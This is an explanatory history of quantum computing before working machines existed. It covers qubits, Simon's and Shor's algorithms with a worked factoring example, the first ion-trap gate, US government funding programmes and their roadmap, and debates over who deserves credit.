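# Building quantum information science before working quantum computers existed

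## Quantum computing before and just after Shor's algorithm

Quantum information science studies how to store, send and process information in systems governed by quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use for atoms, electrons and light. Its best-known subject is the quantum computer, a machine that would use quantum effects to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary ("classical") computer can. In April 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, found that such a machine could break the main forms of public-key encryption. At the time, nobody knew how to build a quantum computer or had demonstrated even a single quantum logic gate, its smallest working part.

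Over the next three decades, defence and intelligence agencies, science funders, philanthropists and companies paid for research on the machine anyway, and for most of that time the theory was far ahead of the hardware. Anyone who funds research on a technology before it exists has reason to care how much of this early work held up, who paid for it and why. Research on the safety of future AI systems is a recent example. Understanding the history takes some physics, but less than readers may expect.

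### Qubits, gates and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is its quantum counterpart: a system with two distinguishable states, such as an atom with a lower and a higher energy, that can also be in a superposition of the two. Physicists write the superposition as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and afterwards the qubit simply is in the state that the reading showed. The original a and b are gone. An experimenter who wants to know them has to prepare the same state many times and count the results, as Wineland (2012), in *Superposition, Entanglement, and Raising Schrödinger’s Cat*, explains for single trapped atoms. (David Wineland led the group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, that later built the first gate.)

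Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. For example, the Hadamard gate turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and turns 1 into the same superposition with a minus sign on the 1. Applying it once to a qubit in state 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice before measuring always gives 0, because the two paths to 1 have opposite amplitudes and cancel, while the amplitudes of the two paths to 0 add up. This effect is called interference, and it does not occur with coin tosses. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* illustrates it with two superpositions that differ only in a minus sign. Measuring them directly would give the same probabilities for both, but applying the same gate to each first gives two different, definite results.

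The state of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of 0s and 1s. For 300 qubits that makes about 10⁹⁰ amplitudes, and *Quantum computing 40 years later* (Preskill, 2021) remarks that nobody could write them all down even using every atom in the visible universe. Measuring the qubits still yields only 300 bits. Popular accounts, including NIST (2025), describe a quantum computer as performing many calculations simultaneously, which is true but incomplete. A machine that evaluated a function on every input at once and then measured would return the value for only one random input, which a pocket calculator could also compute. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange the interference so that the useless answers cancel before the measurement.

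Two systems are entangled when no mixture of independent states can describe the correlation between them. Qubits can become entangled when they interact, for example through the controlled-NOT gate, which flips a second qubit if the first is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. If the first qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and the second starts as 0, the gate leaves the pair in an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Neither qubit then has a definite state of its own. Each reading taken alone is random, but the two always agree. Matching slips of paper in sealed envelopes would also agree, but John Bell showed in 1964 that separated quantum systems can have stronger correlations than any description in classical variables allows. *Quantum computing* (Steane, 1997) treats this result as the first deep insight of the field.

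A stray magnetic field or a scattered photon acts on a qubit much as a measurement does, and the interference disappears. Physicists call this loss of quantum behaviour decoherence. It makes quantum computers hard to build, because the qubits have to interact strongly with one another and with the controls but with nothing else.

The circuit model, the standard description of a quantum computer, omits engineering details. Every qubit starts at 0. The computer then applies a sequence of gates from a short fixed list, each acting on one or two qubits, and the user measures the qubits at the end. The controlled-NOT and the one-qubit gates are together enough to build any operation the theory permits. The size of a computation is the number of gates. An ordinary computer must also be able to write out the circuit quickly, since otherwise the work of designing it could be hard and go uncounted.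 Because the measurement results are partly random, the usual requirement is a correct answer at least two times in three, which a user can improve by repeating the run and taking the majority answer. BQP is the class of problems that such a machine can solve with this reliability in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The case for quantum computing rests entirely on speed, because an ordinary computer could do everything the machine does by keeping track of all the amplitudes, but would take exponentially long as far as anyone knew.

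### From Benioff to Simon

The first people to combine computing and quantum mechanics were interested in questions other than speed. In 1980 the physicist Paul Benioff asked whether a quantum system could compute without dissipating energy, and showed that one could imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of an ordinary computer. That same year the mathematician Yuri Manin pointed out in a Russian book that the description of a quantum system grows rapidly with the system's size.

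In a talk in May 1981, Richard Feynman argued that ordinary computers could never simulate large quantum systems efficiently, but that a computer made of quantum parts might. "Nature isn't classical, dammit," he told the audience. His machine was more of a suggestion than a design. Steane notes that Feynman assumed he could produce any interaction between neighbouring parts, without saying how. A more detailed version from 1985 needed exceedingly high precision, according to Shor's *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022).

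In 1985, David Deutsch, at Oxford, defined a quantum computer by describing a quantum Turing machine. He later added quantum circuits, and he asked whether such a machine could beat ordinary computers at problems unrelated to physics. He was motivated partly by philosophy, because he thought a quantum computer could test the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Shor disagrees, but suspects it is no accident that Feynman and Deutsch were both thinking about the foundations of the theory, since physicists who avoid the strangeness of quantum mechanics also avoid wondering what it might be good for. In lecture slides on the website of the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, Shor recalls doubting that Deutsch's description was rigorous, which he says was his own fault, and that it was useful.

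It was reasonable at the time to doubt that quantum computers would be useful. In 1992 Deutsch and Richard Jozsa found a problem that a quantum computer solves quickly and with certainty, but an ordinary computer with a random number generator also solves it quickly, with a tiny chance of error. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani, at Berkeley, found a stronger example in 1993, in which the quantum computer's advantage grows faster than any polynomial. Their problem was plainly contrived to show this, however, and it relied on an "oracle", a black-box function that the computer can call but not inspect.

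In AWS's *Exploring Simon's Algorithm with Daniel Simon*, Daniel Simon recalls trying to show, as a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, that ordinary computers could simulate quantum ones. He looked for the simplest quantum circuit that resisted simulation, then built a problem around it. The task is to find a hidden string s, given a black-box function that takes strings of n bits. Two different inputs give the same output if and only if they differ in exactly the positions where s has a 1. If s is 110, for instance, then 000 and 110 give the same output, and so do 011 and 101.

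An ordinary computer can only try inputs until two outputs match, which takes about the square root of 2ⁿ tries. The quantum circuit puts all the inputs in superposition, calls the function once, applies a Hadamard gate to each input qubit and measures. Interference removes every string except those that satisfy a linear equation in the bits of s, so each run yields one equation, and roughly n runs are enough to solve for s. For 100-bit strings, the quantum method needs on the order of a hundred calls to the function, while an ordinary computer needs about 10¹⁵.

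Simon sent the paper to STOC, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, but the programme committee, which included Shor, rejected it. In a 2020 interview, which Zierler published as *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor’s algorithm* (2025), Shor says the other members saw the paper as an incremental improvement on Bernstein and Vazirani, and did not want another crazy quantum paper about a model with no connection to real life. Whether Shor fought the decision is less certain than the usual account suggests. In the interview he regrets not having spoken up at all, but in 2022 he wrote that the committee rejected the paper despite his arguing for it. Simon also says that Shor argued for it, but his account is presumably second-hand, so it does not settle the matter. Simon places the episode in 1993, while Shor's dates and the published proceedings point to 1994. Nobody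 disputes that the paper gave Shor what he needed. Simon resubmitted it to the autumn conference, FOCS, alongside Shor's own paper. The two men agreed to merge the papers if only Shor's got in, but FOCS accepted both.

By then theorists had settled what a quantum computer was. In 1993 Andrew Yao proved that quantum Turing machines and quantum circuits solve the same problems in polynomial time when both may make occasional errors, so BQP was the same class whichever of the two models defined it. Theorists could therefore prove results about quantum computers before any existed, and expect those results to hold for any later hardware that met the model's assumptions. The assumption that operations could be made precise enough looked very shaky. Shor conceded that nobody knew how to get any advantage over an ordinary computer if the imprecision of each operation stayed fixed as problems grew,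 and the physicist Rolf Landauer was pressing a similar objection within weeks of the algorithm's discovery.

### How Shor's algorithm works

Simon's hidden string s is a kind of period, because shifting the input by s makes the output repeat. Shor knew that periods can be found with Fourier transforms, the standard mathematical tool for picking out repeating patterns. He also knew that the discrete logarithm, a hard problem in cryptography, involves a period. He first solved a special case of it. Ordinary computers could already handle that case, but the result encouraged him to go on. He solved the general case in April 1994, and factoring within the same week.

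Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The running time of the best known classical method, the number field sieve, grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. The number of steps in the quantum part of Shor's method grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of digits.

Most of Shor's algorithm is ordinary arithmetic. Factoring N = 15 starts with choosing a smaller number a that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Dividing the powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. This means 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50, so the factors of 15 must appear in those two numbers. Euclid's algorithm, which finds greatest common divisors quickly even for enormous numbers, gives 3 for 48 and 15, and 5 for 50 and 15. The method fails if the period is odd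 or if the larger of the two numbers is a multiple of N. For a product of two different odd primes, a random choice of a succeeds at least half the time, and after a failure another can be tried.

Number theorists had known since the 1970s that factoring could be reduced to finding a period. This did not help them factor large numbers, because for a number with hundreds of digits, the period can also have hundreds of digits, and listing remainders until they repeat would take too long. Shor's algorithm uses the quantum computer only to find the period.

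It does so in four steps.

1. Choose a power of 2 between N² and 2N². For N = 15 this is 256, which takes eight qubits. Put them in an equal superposition of all the numbers from 0 to 255.
2. Treat those numbers as exponents, and compute the remainder of 7 to each exponent in a second set of qubits. Every exponent is now entangled with its remainder. Suppose, to make the next step easier to picture, that someone reads the second set and finds 7. The first set is left in a superposition of the exponents that give 7, namely 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 253: sixty-four numbers, each 4 apart. Reading the first set at this stage would produce one of them at random and reveal nothing about the spacing.
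3. Apply the quantum Fourier transform. It sends each exponent x to a superposition of all the numbers c from 0 to 255, and gives each c an amplitude that one can picture as a clock hand turned through xc/256 of a full circle. For any particular c, sixty-four hands now add together, each turned 4c/256 of a circle further than the one before. If that is a whole number of circles, all the hands point the same way and reinforce one another. For every other c they spread evenly around the dial and cancel exactly.
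4. Measure. Only 0, 64, 128 and 192 can appear, each with probability one quarter.

| Reading | Reading ÷ 256 | What it says about the period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nothing; run again |
| 64 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 128 | 1/2 | 2, which fails because 7² leaves 4 and not 1; its double, 4, works |
| 192 | 3/4 | 4 |

The numbers come out cleanly because 4 divides 256. In general the period does not divide the power of 2, and the readings only cluster near the right places. Shor plots an example with N = 33 and a = 5, where the period is 10 and the peaks sit near multiples of 25.6. The ordinary computer then looks for the fraction closest to the reading with a denominator below N. A power of 2 that is at least N² guarantees that at most one such fraction fits closely enough.

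The quantum Fourier transform also needs few gates. It takes 36 on eight qubits, and the count grows roughly as the square of the number of qubits, while the number of amplitudes it acts on doubles with each added qubit. Some of those gates rotate phases by angles too small for any laboratory to produce accurately, but Don Coppersmith of IBM showed that one can omit the smallest rotations and still factor numbers.

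A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break RSA, the encryption system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978. In RSA, a user makes public a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with N, but decrypting it takes a key that is easy to work out from the primes, so whoever factors N can read the messages. Other systems rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which means finding the exponent when given a prime p, a base g and the remainder after a power of g is divided by p. With p = 7, g = 3 and remainder 6, the exponent is 3, because 3³ is 27, which leaves 6 when divided by 7. Classical methods are impractical when the prime has several hundred digits. Shor's algorithm, using two Fourier transforms, finds the exponent in polynomial time, so switching from RSA to a system based on discrete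 logarithms would not have protected messages from a quantum computer.

Nobody had proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, although no fast method was known, and few problems had a known quantum advantage. Shor made both points on the newsgroup sci.crypt on 22 May 1994, in a post that Clark (1994) forwarded to a mailing list for cryptography enthusiasts as *Shore on Quantum Computers*. Besides factoring and discrete logarithms, Shor could name only a few contrived-looking problems and, probably, the simulation of quantum mechanics. He also warned against factoring by simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one, which would be slower than trying every divisor in turn.

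### How the news spread in 1994

Shor had told almost nobody what he was working on because he thought it was a long shot. Once he had a quantum algorithm for discrete logarithms, he showed it to a few colleagues at Bell Labs, one of whom, Jeff Lagarias, found a small error that was easy to fix. Shor then presented the algorithm at an in-house seminar on a Tuesday in April. That weekend, Vazirani called to say he had heard that Shor could factor on a quantum computer. The talk had not mentioned factoring, but the news had become garbled by the time it reached Berkeley. Shor had solved factoring since the talk, so he explained the solution over the phone.

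In early May Shor gave a last-minute talk at a number theory meeting at Cornell, and in mid-May Vazirani presented the algorithm at the Santa Fe Institute. Requests for the paper came in so fast that Shor sent out unfinished drafts, and he was still answering questions about their mistakes long after he had corrected them. Clark's message in May suggests the mood among cryptography enthusiasts. He called the implications breathtaking, but admitted in the same sentence that nobody had built even a quantum logic element.

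Physicists who could build a quantum computer heard about the subject in August 1994. Artur Ekert, a young researcher at Oxford, spoke about quantum computing at the International Conference on Atomic Physics in Boulder, Colorado. His audience worked with lasers and single atoms, and most were new to the subject. He told NIST that their enthusiasm amazed him. The same month, the NIST physicist Charles Clark held a workshop on quantum computing and communication at the agency's site in Gaithersburg, Maryland. NIST calls it the first major workshop on these topics, but that depends on what counts as "major", since Shor recalls that a workshop in Turin that October was already the second or third in its series. The Gaithersburg workshop was a response to Shor's factoring algorithm, and a government laboratory organised it within four months of the discovery, before Shor's paper appeared in the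 FOCS proceedings in November.

### Ion traps and the first gate

Until 1994 quantum computing was "essentially academic", as *The Los Alamos Trapped Ion Quantum Computer Experiment* put it, because it lacked an algorithm for a problem anyone cared about and hardware that anyone could realistically build. Shor supplied the algorithm that year. At the end of November, Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, theorists who had both spent time in Boulder and knew of Ekert's talk, submitted a hardware proposal.

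They proposed holding a row of ions, which are electrically charged atoms, in an electromagnetic trap and addressing each one with a laser. Two internal energy states of each ion serve as a qubit. The ions are too far apart for their internal states to affect one another directly, but they repel each other electrically, so the row vibrates as a unit and the vibration can carry information between ions. A laser pulse transfers one ion's state into the shared vibration. A second set of pulses performs a gate between the vibration and another ion, and a last pulse returns the first ion's state to that ion. This lets any two ions in the row interact.

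Earlier designs had relied on precision or cooling that nobody could achieve, but Cirac and Zoller's called for equipment that builders of atomic clocks had already developed over nearly two decades. These clocks work by putting atoms in a superposition of two energy states and protecting it for as long as possible. Wineland began a laser-cooling project at Boulder in 1977 and had cooled ions by the following spring. In 1986 his group watched a single mercury ion jump between two states. The ion glowed under a laser in one state and stayed dark in the other, which is an almost perfect way to read out a qubit. According to a 2001 NIST web page, the group had also wanted to entangle ions, before Cirac and Zoller's proposal, to reduce the noise in its clocks.

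Monroe, Meekhof and colleagues (1995), in *Demonstration of a Fundamental Quantum Logic Gate*, reported a controlled-NOT gate. Their paper reached the journal in July, two months after Cirac and Zoller's appeared in print. They stored both qubits in a single beryllium ion. The ion's two lowest levels of vibration were the control qubit, and two of its internal states were the target. They cooled the ion until it was in its lowest vibrational state more than 95 per cent of the time, then applied three laser pulses that produced the gate through interference. The first pulse rotated the target a quarter of a cycle, and the third rotated it back. The middle pulse had an effect only if the ion was vibrating. It then reversed the sign of one part of the superposition, so that the two rotations added up to a flip instead of cancelling.

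The team prepared each of the four possible inputs and found the correct output with high probability. They did not measure the full transformation, including its phases, but a second experiment showed that the target's interference pattern inverted when the control changed from 0 to 1, as expected.

NIST's recent account describes the group as entangling qubits in beryllium "ions", but the experiment used a single ion and was further from a computer than the plural suggests. A gate between two separately addressed ions, as Cirac and Zoller had proposed, was not demonstrated until 2003. Monroe and colleagues wrote in their own paper that a two-qubit register was "not useful for computation". Their gate took about 50 microseconds, and decoherence set in at a rate of a few thousand times a second, so the ion could perform only a handful of operations before the superposition was lost. Factoring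 a number of cryptographic size would take something like a billion. In 1997 Steane, a contributor to the theory, did not expect to see a machine that could factor large numbers in his lifetime.

The Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office funded the experiment. The Office of Naval Research had also given seed money to Wineland's laser-cooling project in 1977, when the only application he could offer was a better clock.

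## The first government programmes, 1995 to 2007

On 11 October 1995, three months after the Boulder group submitted its paper on the first quantum gate, the Army Research Office (ARO) advertised for proposals in the *Commerce Business Daily*, where federal agencies listed what they wanted to buy. The ARO, which funds outside research for the US Army, was one of the group's sponsors. The ARO's notice, *Comparative Analysis of Quantum Computer Implementations* (1995), offered a total of $750,000 for several one-year studies.

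ARO wanted to know which physical system would make the best qubit. Applicants could propose theoretical or experimental work in atomic, optical or solid-state physics, as long as they had a specific computer architecture in mind. They did not have to build anything, but lead investigators had to be US citizens. ARO had already sponsored a workshop on quantum cryptography and quantum computing, and its general nanotechnology programme was inviting proposals on the fundamentals of quantum computation.

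The Army Research Office (ARO) is a mission agency, a government body that funds research to serve its own task rather than science in general. Two other mission agencies joined it. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, so Shor's algorithm mattered to both tasks. The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA) funded research for the intelligence agencies and had close ties to the NSA; its contact for quantum computing had an NSA e-mail address. In July 2000 the three agencies issued a joint call for proposals, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers* (2000). They wanted experiments that would demonstrate quantum logic, along with smaller studies of error correction, algorithms, complexity, decoherence and entanglement.

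The Army ran the process, and its research office (ARO) handled an unusual amount of it for a field with so many sponsors. Henry Everitt, a physicist at ARO, was the contact on the 1995 notice and on the joint calls of 2000, 2001 and 2004. According to *Quantum Information at NIST and the Federal Research Agenda* (Williams, 2004), Everitt handled most of the calls, as well as the NSA and ARDA money that went to universities. He also chaired an informal group of government agencies that met twice a year to coordinate their work in the field.

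In 2000 the funders wanted "proof-of-concept demonstrations" but did not say how large. A year later, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers* (2001) set a minimum of several entangling operations on at least three qubits by the end of a three-year project. This was demanding, since even in 2004 a panel of experts writing for ARDA placed most of the field at the single-qubit stage.

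### DARPA's programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which backs high-risk technology for the US military, separately began funding Quantum Information and Computation (QUIC) in 1996. QUIC was a joint project of Caltech, MIT and the University of Southern California, and ARO administered the grant. In October 2000 DARPA issued the call for its first large programme in the field, *Quantum Information Science and Technology (QuIST)* (2000). QuIST had a planned budget of about $100 million for fiscal years 2001 to 2005, or about $20 million a year, more than 25 times what ARO had offered in 1995.

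DARPA's interests were broader than ARO's. It sought work on algorithms, fault tolerance and the limits of quantum speedups, but also on secure communication, very precise clock synchronisation, sources and detectors for single photons, and repeaters to carry qubits over long distances. For computing, it wanted types of qubit that could eventually scale to more than 1,000, when experimenters could control only a handful. It excluded work that would mainly improve existing practice, and it judged applicants partly on how their results might reach the Department of Defense.

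One of DARPA's grants went to researchers designing the layout of a quantum computer before a working one existed. In September 2001, the agency agreed to fund a Quantum Architecture Research Center at MIT and the University of California's Davis and Berkeley campuses, as the Foresight Institute's *DARPA funds collaborative quantum computing center* records. The grant was worth $3 million over five years, according to SpaceNews' *How to build a super fast computer that uses the bizarre properties*.

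Quantum communication produced working equipment sooner than quantum computing did. Defense Industry Daily's *Schrodinger’s Contracts* reports that a DARPA network for quantum key distribution began running continuously at BBN's laboratories in October 2003. Such a network sends encryption keys as quantum states, which an eavesdropper disturbs in a detectable way. It needs single photons and good detectors, which are much easier to obtain than a quantum computer. DARPA's QuIST funding for NIST also went mainly to communication.

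### The terms of the 2004 call

In June 2004, the U.S. Army Research Office (ARO) and ARDA set out their funding rules most fully in ARO's *Experimental and Theoretical Development of Quantum Computers*. They invited four types of proposal.

| Type of proposal | Who would do the work | Length | Expected request per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept maturation | A large team building qubits and gates | Four years | $500,000 to $1 million |
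| Short-term innovative concept | One or two investigators with a new kind of hardware | One to three years | Under $300,000 |
| Quantum algorithm | Theorists, with no experiments allowed | Up to three years | Under $200,000 |
| Graduate fellowship | A student who was a US citizen | Three years | Under $50,000 |

Most of the conditions applied to the large teams. Each had to combine theory with fabrication and measurement, and commit to yearly numerical milestones for measures such as decoherence times and the accuracy of operations. By the end of four years, a team had to have designed a logical qubit, which is one protected unit of information encoded across several physical qubits. It did not have to build the logical qubit, but it had to demonstrate the physical qubits, the entangling operations and enough error correction to remove the main obstacles.

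Reviewers would visit in the second year. If a team had missed the milestones in its own proposal, its third-year funding would cover only student-related expenses, and the project would then end. This let the funders stop a failing project without abruptly cutting off its graduate students. It also gave teams a reason to promise milestones they were sure to reach, although competition for the awards presumably encouraged more ambitious ones.

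The call also required investigators working alone or in pairs to propose a new idea for hardware. Under earlier calls, a physicist could apply to settle one open question about an established type of hardware, develop one useful technique for it, or measure one of its properties. ARO and ARDA would now consider such proposals only as part of a large team's project, and directed the rest to their other programmes.

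ARO and ARDA told theorists working on algorithms to "presuppose the existence of a fully functional quantum computer" and ask what it could be used for. Proposers had to compare each quantum algorithm with the best classical one for the same problem and count everything it used: qubits, gates, memory, classical computing before and after, the chance of success and the number of repeat runs. The agencies preferred worst-case analysis, and anyone using averages had to state exactly what they were averaging over.

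These rules guarded against comparing a quantum algorithm with too weak a classical one, which is an easy mistake to make when nobody can run the program, as Deutsch and Jozsa's problem had shown. ARO and ARDA also accepted proposals on what a working quantum computer could not do, and encouraged proofs of lower bounds, which show that no algorithm can beat a certain speed. Theory projects cost under $600,000 for three years, compared with as much as $4 million for a hardware team.

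The fellowships were meant to bring more US citizens into the field. Neither the supervisor nor the university had to be American. A fellowship could outlast the grant it supplemented. However, a student who changed advisers or left quantum computing lost it, and the unspent money went back to the government. ARO and ARDA did not say why citizenship mattered, but presumably they wanted people they could later hire for classified work.

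### The roadmap to 2012

Every proposal in 2004 had to explain how it would conform to, or go beyond, ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004). Richard Hughes of Los Alamos chaired the panel of 18 researchers who wrote it. Other members included Wineland, Vazirani, Ekert and the IBM physicist David DiVincenzo. The panel first met in La Jolla, California, in January 2002, released a first version that December and revised it in April 2004. Most of its later meetings took place at the funders' annual August review in Nashville.

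The panel wanted the field to have several kinds of small quantum computer by 2012 for testing designs and algorithms. It set two intermediate technical goals.

The goal was for experimenters to be able, by 2007, to encode one logical qubit in several physical ones, correct its errors repeatedly, and transfer its state accurately to another set of physical qubits. The panel thought this would take about ten physical qubits.

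By 2012, researchers were to implement a concatenated code, in which each qubit that makes up a logical qubit is itself encoded in several others for extra protection. This would take about 50 physical qubits, enough to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits and to approach the limit of what ordinary computers could simulate.

The panel wrote that these goals were desired outcomes, not predictions. But in the same document it also said it was realistic to predict that small-scale fault-tolerant computing, which means computing reliably with faulty parts, could arrive within a decade. Most of the researchers who commented on the first version found the goals ambitious but attainable. In 2004 the panel considered setting a faster timetable but decided against it because the uncertainties were still too large.

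Experimenters reached the first goal about 14 years late, nearly twenty years after the panel set it. In 2011 a group at Innsbruck repeatedly corrected errors in a small row of ions, but its code handled only one of the two basic kinds of error. In 2021 the same group moved a logical state from one set of ions to another. That year a team at Honeywell also repeatedly corrected both kinds of error in a logical qubit on a ten-qubit machine, so the panel's estimate of ten qubits was about right.

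Whether the second goal was met depends on how literally one reads it. In 2005 physicists working with David Cory, a member of the panel, ran a small concatenated code on four atomic nuclei in a liquid. This met the goal's wording seven years early, but the code protected against only one type of error, and the panel did not expect the method to scale. The machine the panel had in mind came much later. In 2019 Google published results from a 53-qubit chip near the limit of classical simulation, but it had no error correction. Experimenters did not run algorithms on several logical qubits at that scale until the 2020s.

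The panel did better on the question ARO had asked in 1995, which was in effect to name the most promising kind of qubit. Its members all agreed that it was too soon to say, and that the eventual technology might not exist yet. They sorted the hardware into eight groups, including ions, neutral atoms, photons, superconducting circuits and nuclear magnetic resonance. They rated seven of the groups twice, once for progress so far and once for potential. The eighth, a catch-all for unusual designs, was too varied to rate.

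The panel based the second rating on DiVincenzo's criteria. Under these, a usable quantum computer needs well-understood qubits whose number can grow, a way to set them to a known starting state, decoherence times much longer than a gate takes, a complete set of gates, and a way to read out individual qubits. The two ratings could differ sharply. Magnetic resonance in liquids had already passed many of the milestones but had poor prospects of scaling to more qubits. The panel still valued it as a way to learn how to control qubits.

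ARDA's decision not to back a single type of device turned out well. In 2007 physicists at Yale invented the transmon, a superconducting qubit that resists a common kind of electrical noise, and IBM and Google later built their quantum computers with it. If ARDA had put all its funding into the leading device of 2004, it would have chosen before the transmon existed.

Theory was hard to fit into the roadmap. The panel conceded that theorists had often made unexpected advances that prompted experiments, and that it was difficult to schedule such breakthroughs or measure progress towards them. Shor, for example, probably could not have drawn up a schedule for his factoring algorithm in 1993. The first version of the roadmap mostly confined theory to a historical account, which the panel later called perhaps that version's least satisfactory feature. The second version gave theory a full section.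 Two months later, ARO and ARDA nevertheless told algorithm researchers to submit a schedule of measurable milestones for removing "key theoretical barriers".

### What the government spent

The published calls give the size of individual programmes, but adding them up does not give a yearly total. Williams showed a chart of US government spending on the field from 1995 to 2003. Its scale ended at $120 million a year, so spending presumably stayed below that. QuIST alone would have averaged about a sixth of the $120 million. The scale of his NIST chart, which included money from other agencies, ended at $10 million.

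Even a precise total of publicly reported spending would be too low, because it would omit classified work. *NSA keys into quantum computing* (Cartwright, 2014) describes documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which showed that the agency had a classified programme to build a quantum computer for breaking encryption. The programme's cost and start date cannot be determined from published grants.

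Other governments also funded the field. Williams put a new European Union initiative at about €8 million and the national programmes of eight European countries at about €10 million together in 2000. He listed $8 million a year from Japan's trade ministry and about A$5 million for an Australian centre. Some of these sums are annual and others may not be, so they can't be reliably ranked. Williams also told his audience that the United States did not lead in every technology. He said the Australian effort to build qubits from single phosphorus atoms in silicon was large compared with any American programme.

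### Glickman's explanation

Susannah Glickman, a historian at Stony Brook University, came to the subject as an undergraduate writing algorithms for quantum computers. In *Susannah Glickman* (Pugliese, 2026), she says she could not understand why anyone wrote algorithms for computers that might never exist. Her supervisor pointed out that Charles Babbage had developed a theory of computation without foreseeing modern computers. That answer did not satisfy her because it did not explain who was paying and why. She later interviewed many of the field's early researchers for a doctorate at Columbia University.

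Crease's *Why was so much spent on quantum computers before they even existed?* summarises Glickman's answer, which is that advocates of quantum computing could reuse an argument that officials already accepted. American scientists and politicians had long argued that technology follows a natural course, and that a nation that falls behind puts its power and security at risk. The semiconductor industry had used this argument to win government support for competing first with the Soviet Union and then with Japan. Its best evidence was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Glickman sees the law as largely self-fulfilling, since companies and governments invested to keep it true.

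The second part is the scale of the promises. Backers said quantum computers would break most encryption, supply unbreakable replacements and solve intractable problems in chemistry and biology. Famous physicists such as Feynman and John Wheeler lent the subject credibility. Glickman takes no position on whether the promises were true.

Documents of the time linked quantum information to the shrinking of computer components. When leading researchers made their case to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, in 1999, they began with the end of Moore's law, which they expected in under 20 years. In a 2004 slide headed "Quantum Information may be Inevitable", Williams argued that shrinking components would soon reach the size of atoms. ARO had put its first call under nanotechnology.

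Her explanation seems weaker for the NSA. Shor's algorithm was a mathematical result about codes that the agency relied on or wanted to break, so it had reason to be interested without a theory of national decline. It did not know whether anyone could build a machine to run the algorithm. Barry Barker, the NSA's technical director for quantum computing, told Seffers in *National Security Drives Quantum Computer Research* that the agency had to understand how likely such computers were and what threat they posed. Research on that question is useful to a code agency even if it shows that the machine will not work. The longer-term promises about chemistry or industry would have mattered more to DARPA and the NSF.

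The comparison with Moore's law also fails for the roadmap. Glickman notes that roadmaps helped turn Moore's law into an expectation that the whole industry planned around. ARO and ARDA likewise made applicants tie their milestones to the 2007 and 2012 goals, but those goals slipped by a decade or more. Builders of quantum computers had no product to sell, whereas chip makers could use the proceeds from each generation of chips to develop the next.

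### Whether the money made the field

Gil Herrera, the NSA's research director, said the agency was "integral to the foundation" of quantum computing, MeriTalk reported. He said that most of the major advances were rooted in NSA funding, and that the agency had supported hundreds if not thousands of doctoral students over nearly 30 years. His examples were an Australian project on silicon qubits and work at Yale on what MeriTalk calls "the transmission of qubits", almost certainly meaning the transmon.

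Barker had described the NSA's role more modestly in about 2010. He said the agency began working in the field in the mid-1990s, when the subject was purely mathematical, and had played a substantial role as one group among several.

*Quantum Information Science* (1999), the National Science Foundation's report on an October workshop in Arlington, Virginia, credited the most spectacular advances largely to individual "zealots" who had crossed disciplinary boundaries without dedicated support, and sometimes against active discouragement. It said the NSF could provide stable, long-term funding for the foundations of the subject in a way that mission agencies "cannot (and have not)". Young researchers with good doctorates were often leaving the field because no such funding existed.

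The nine members of the steering committee worked in the field and were asking the NSF for money, so they had good reason to stress what other agencies had failed to do. "Without dedicated support" meant that researchers had no programme for quantum computing, not that they were unpaid. Shor found his algorithm while on a Bell Labs salary, and Wineland, who sat on the committee, worked in a government laboratory with money from the Navy and the Army. The committee also credited the NSA, which it had little reason to flatter, writing that the United States, through the NSA in particular, led the effort to build a large quantum computer. On the broader foundations, they thought the country lagged far behind Europe.

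The dates mostly support crediting the founding ideas to the zealots rather than to government funding. Deutsch, Simon and Shor had finished their main work by the spring of 1994. The Army Research Office did not ask for full proposals under its first call until March 1996. The Boulder group had already demonstrated its quantum logic gate by then, and Shor had published the first quantum error-correcting code, so the call funded none of this work. The gate did have military funding, but it grew out of the group's work on clocks. According to Williams, Wineland had suggested using entangled states in clocks as early as 1992. Chris Monroe, the gate paper's lead author, told NIST that quantum information "sort of fell in our laps".

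NSA money often reached universities through ARO, so the NSA may have funded some of the research credited only to the Army in published acknowledgements. That could raise the NSA's share of the early experiments, but it would not change the order of events in the theory.

The agencies have a much stronger claim to credit for the hardware after 1995 than for the theory. A theorist needs a salary and colleagues, while an experimental group also needs lasers, vacuum chambers or refrigerators, and people who can keep them running for years. The researchers at Arlington wanted most of the NSF's money to go to individuals and small groups, but admitted that this model would get harder to sustain as experiments became more demanding. Seffers reports that companies had little reason to pay for the work themselves, because they expected limited uses and profits. The ARDA panel found in 2004 that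 more graduate students wanted to work on quantum computing than many departments could support.

Governments abroad might have paid for some of this work if the American agencies had not, and a few were already doing so. Foreign and American support can be hard to separate, however. Williams listed the Australian silicon project as foreign competition in 2004, and Herrera later claimed it as a success of NSA funding. Without the mission agencies, theory would probably have developed much as it did, at least until 1996, but American experiments would probably have been fewer and come later.

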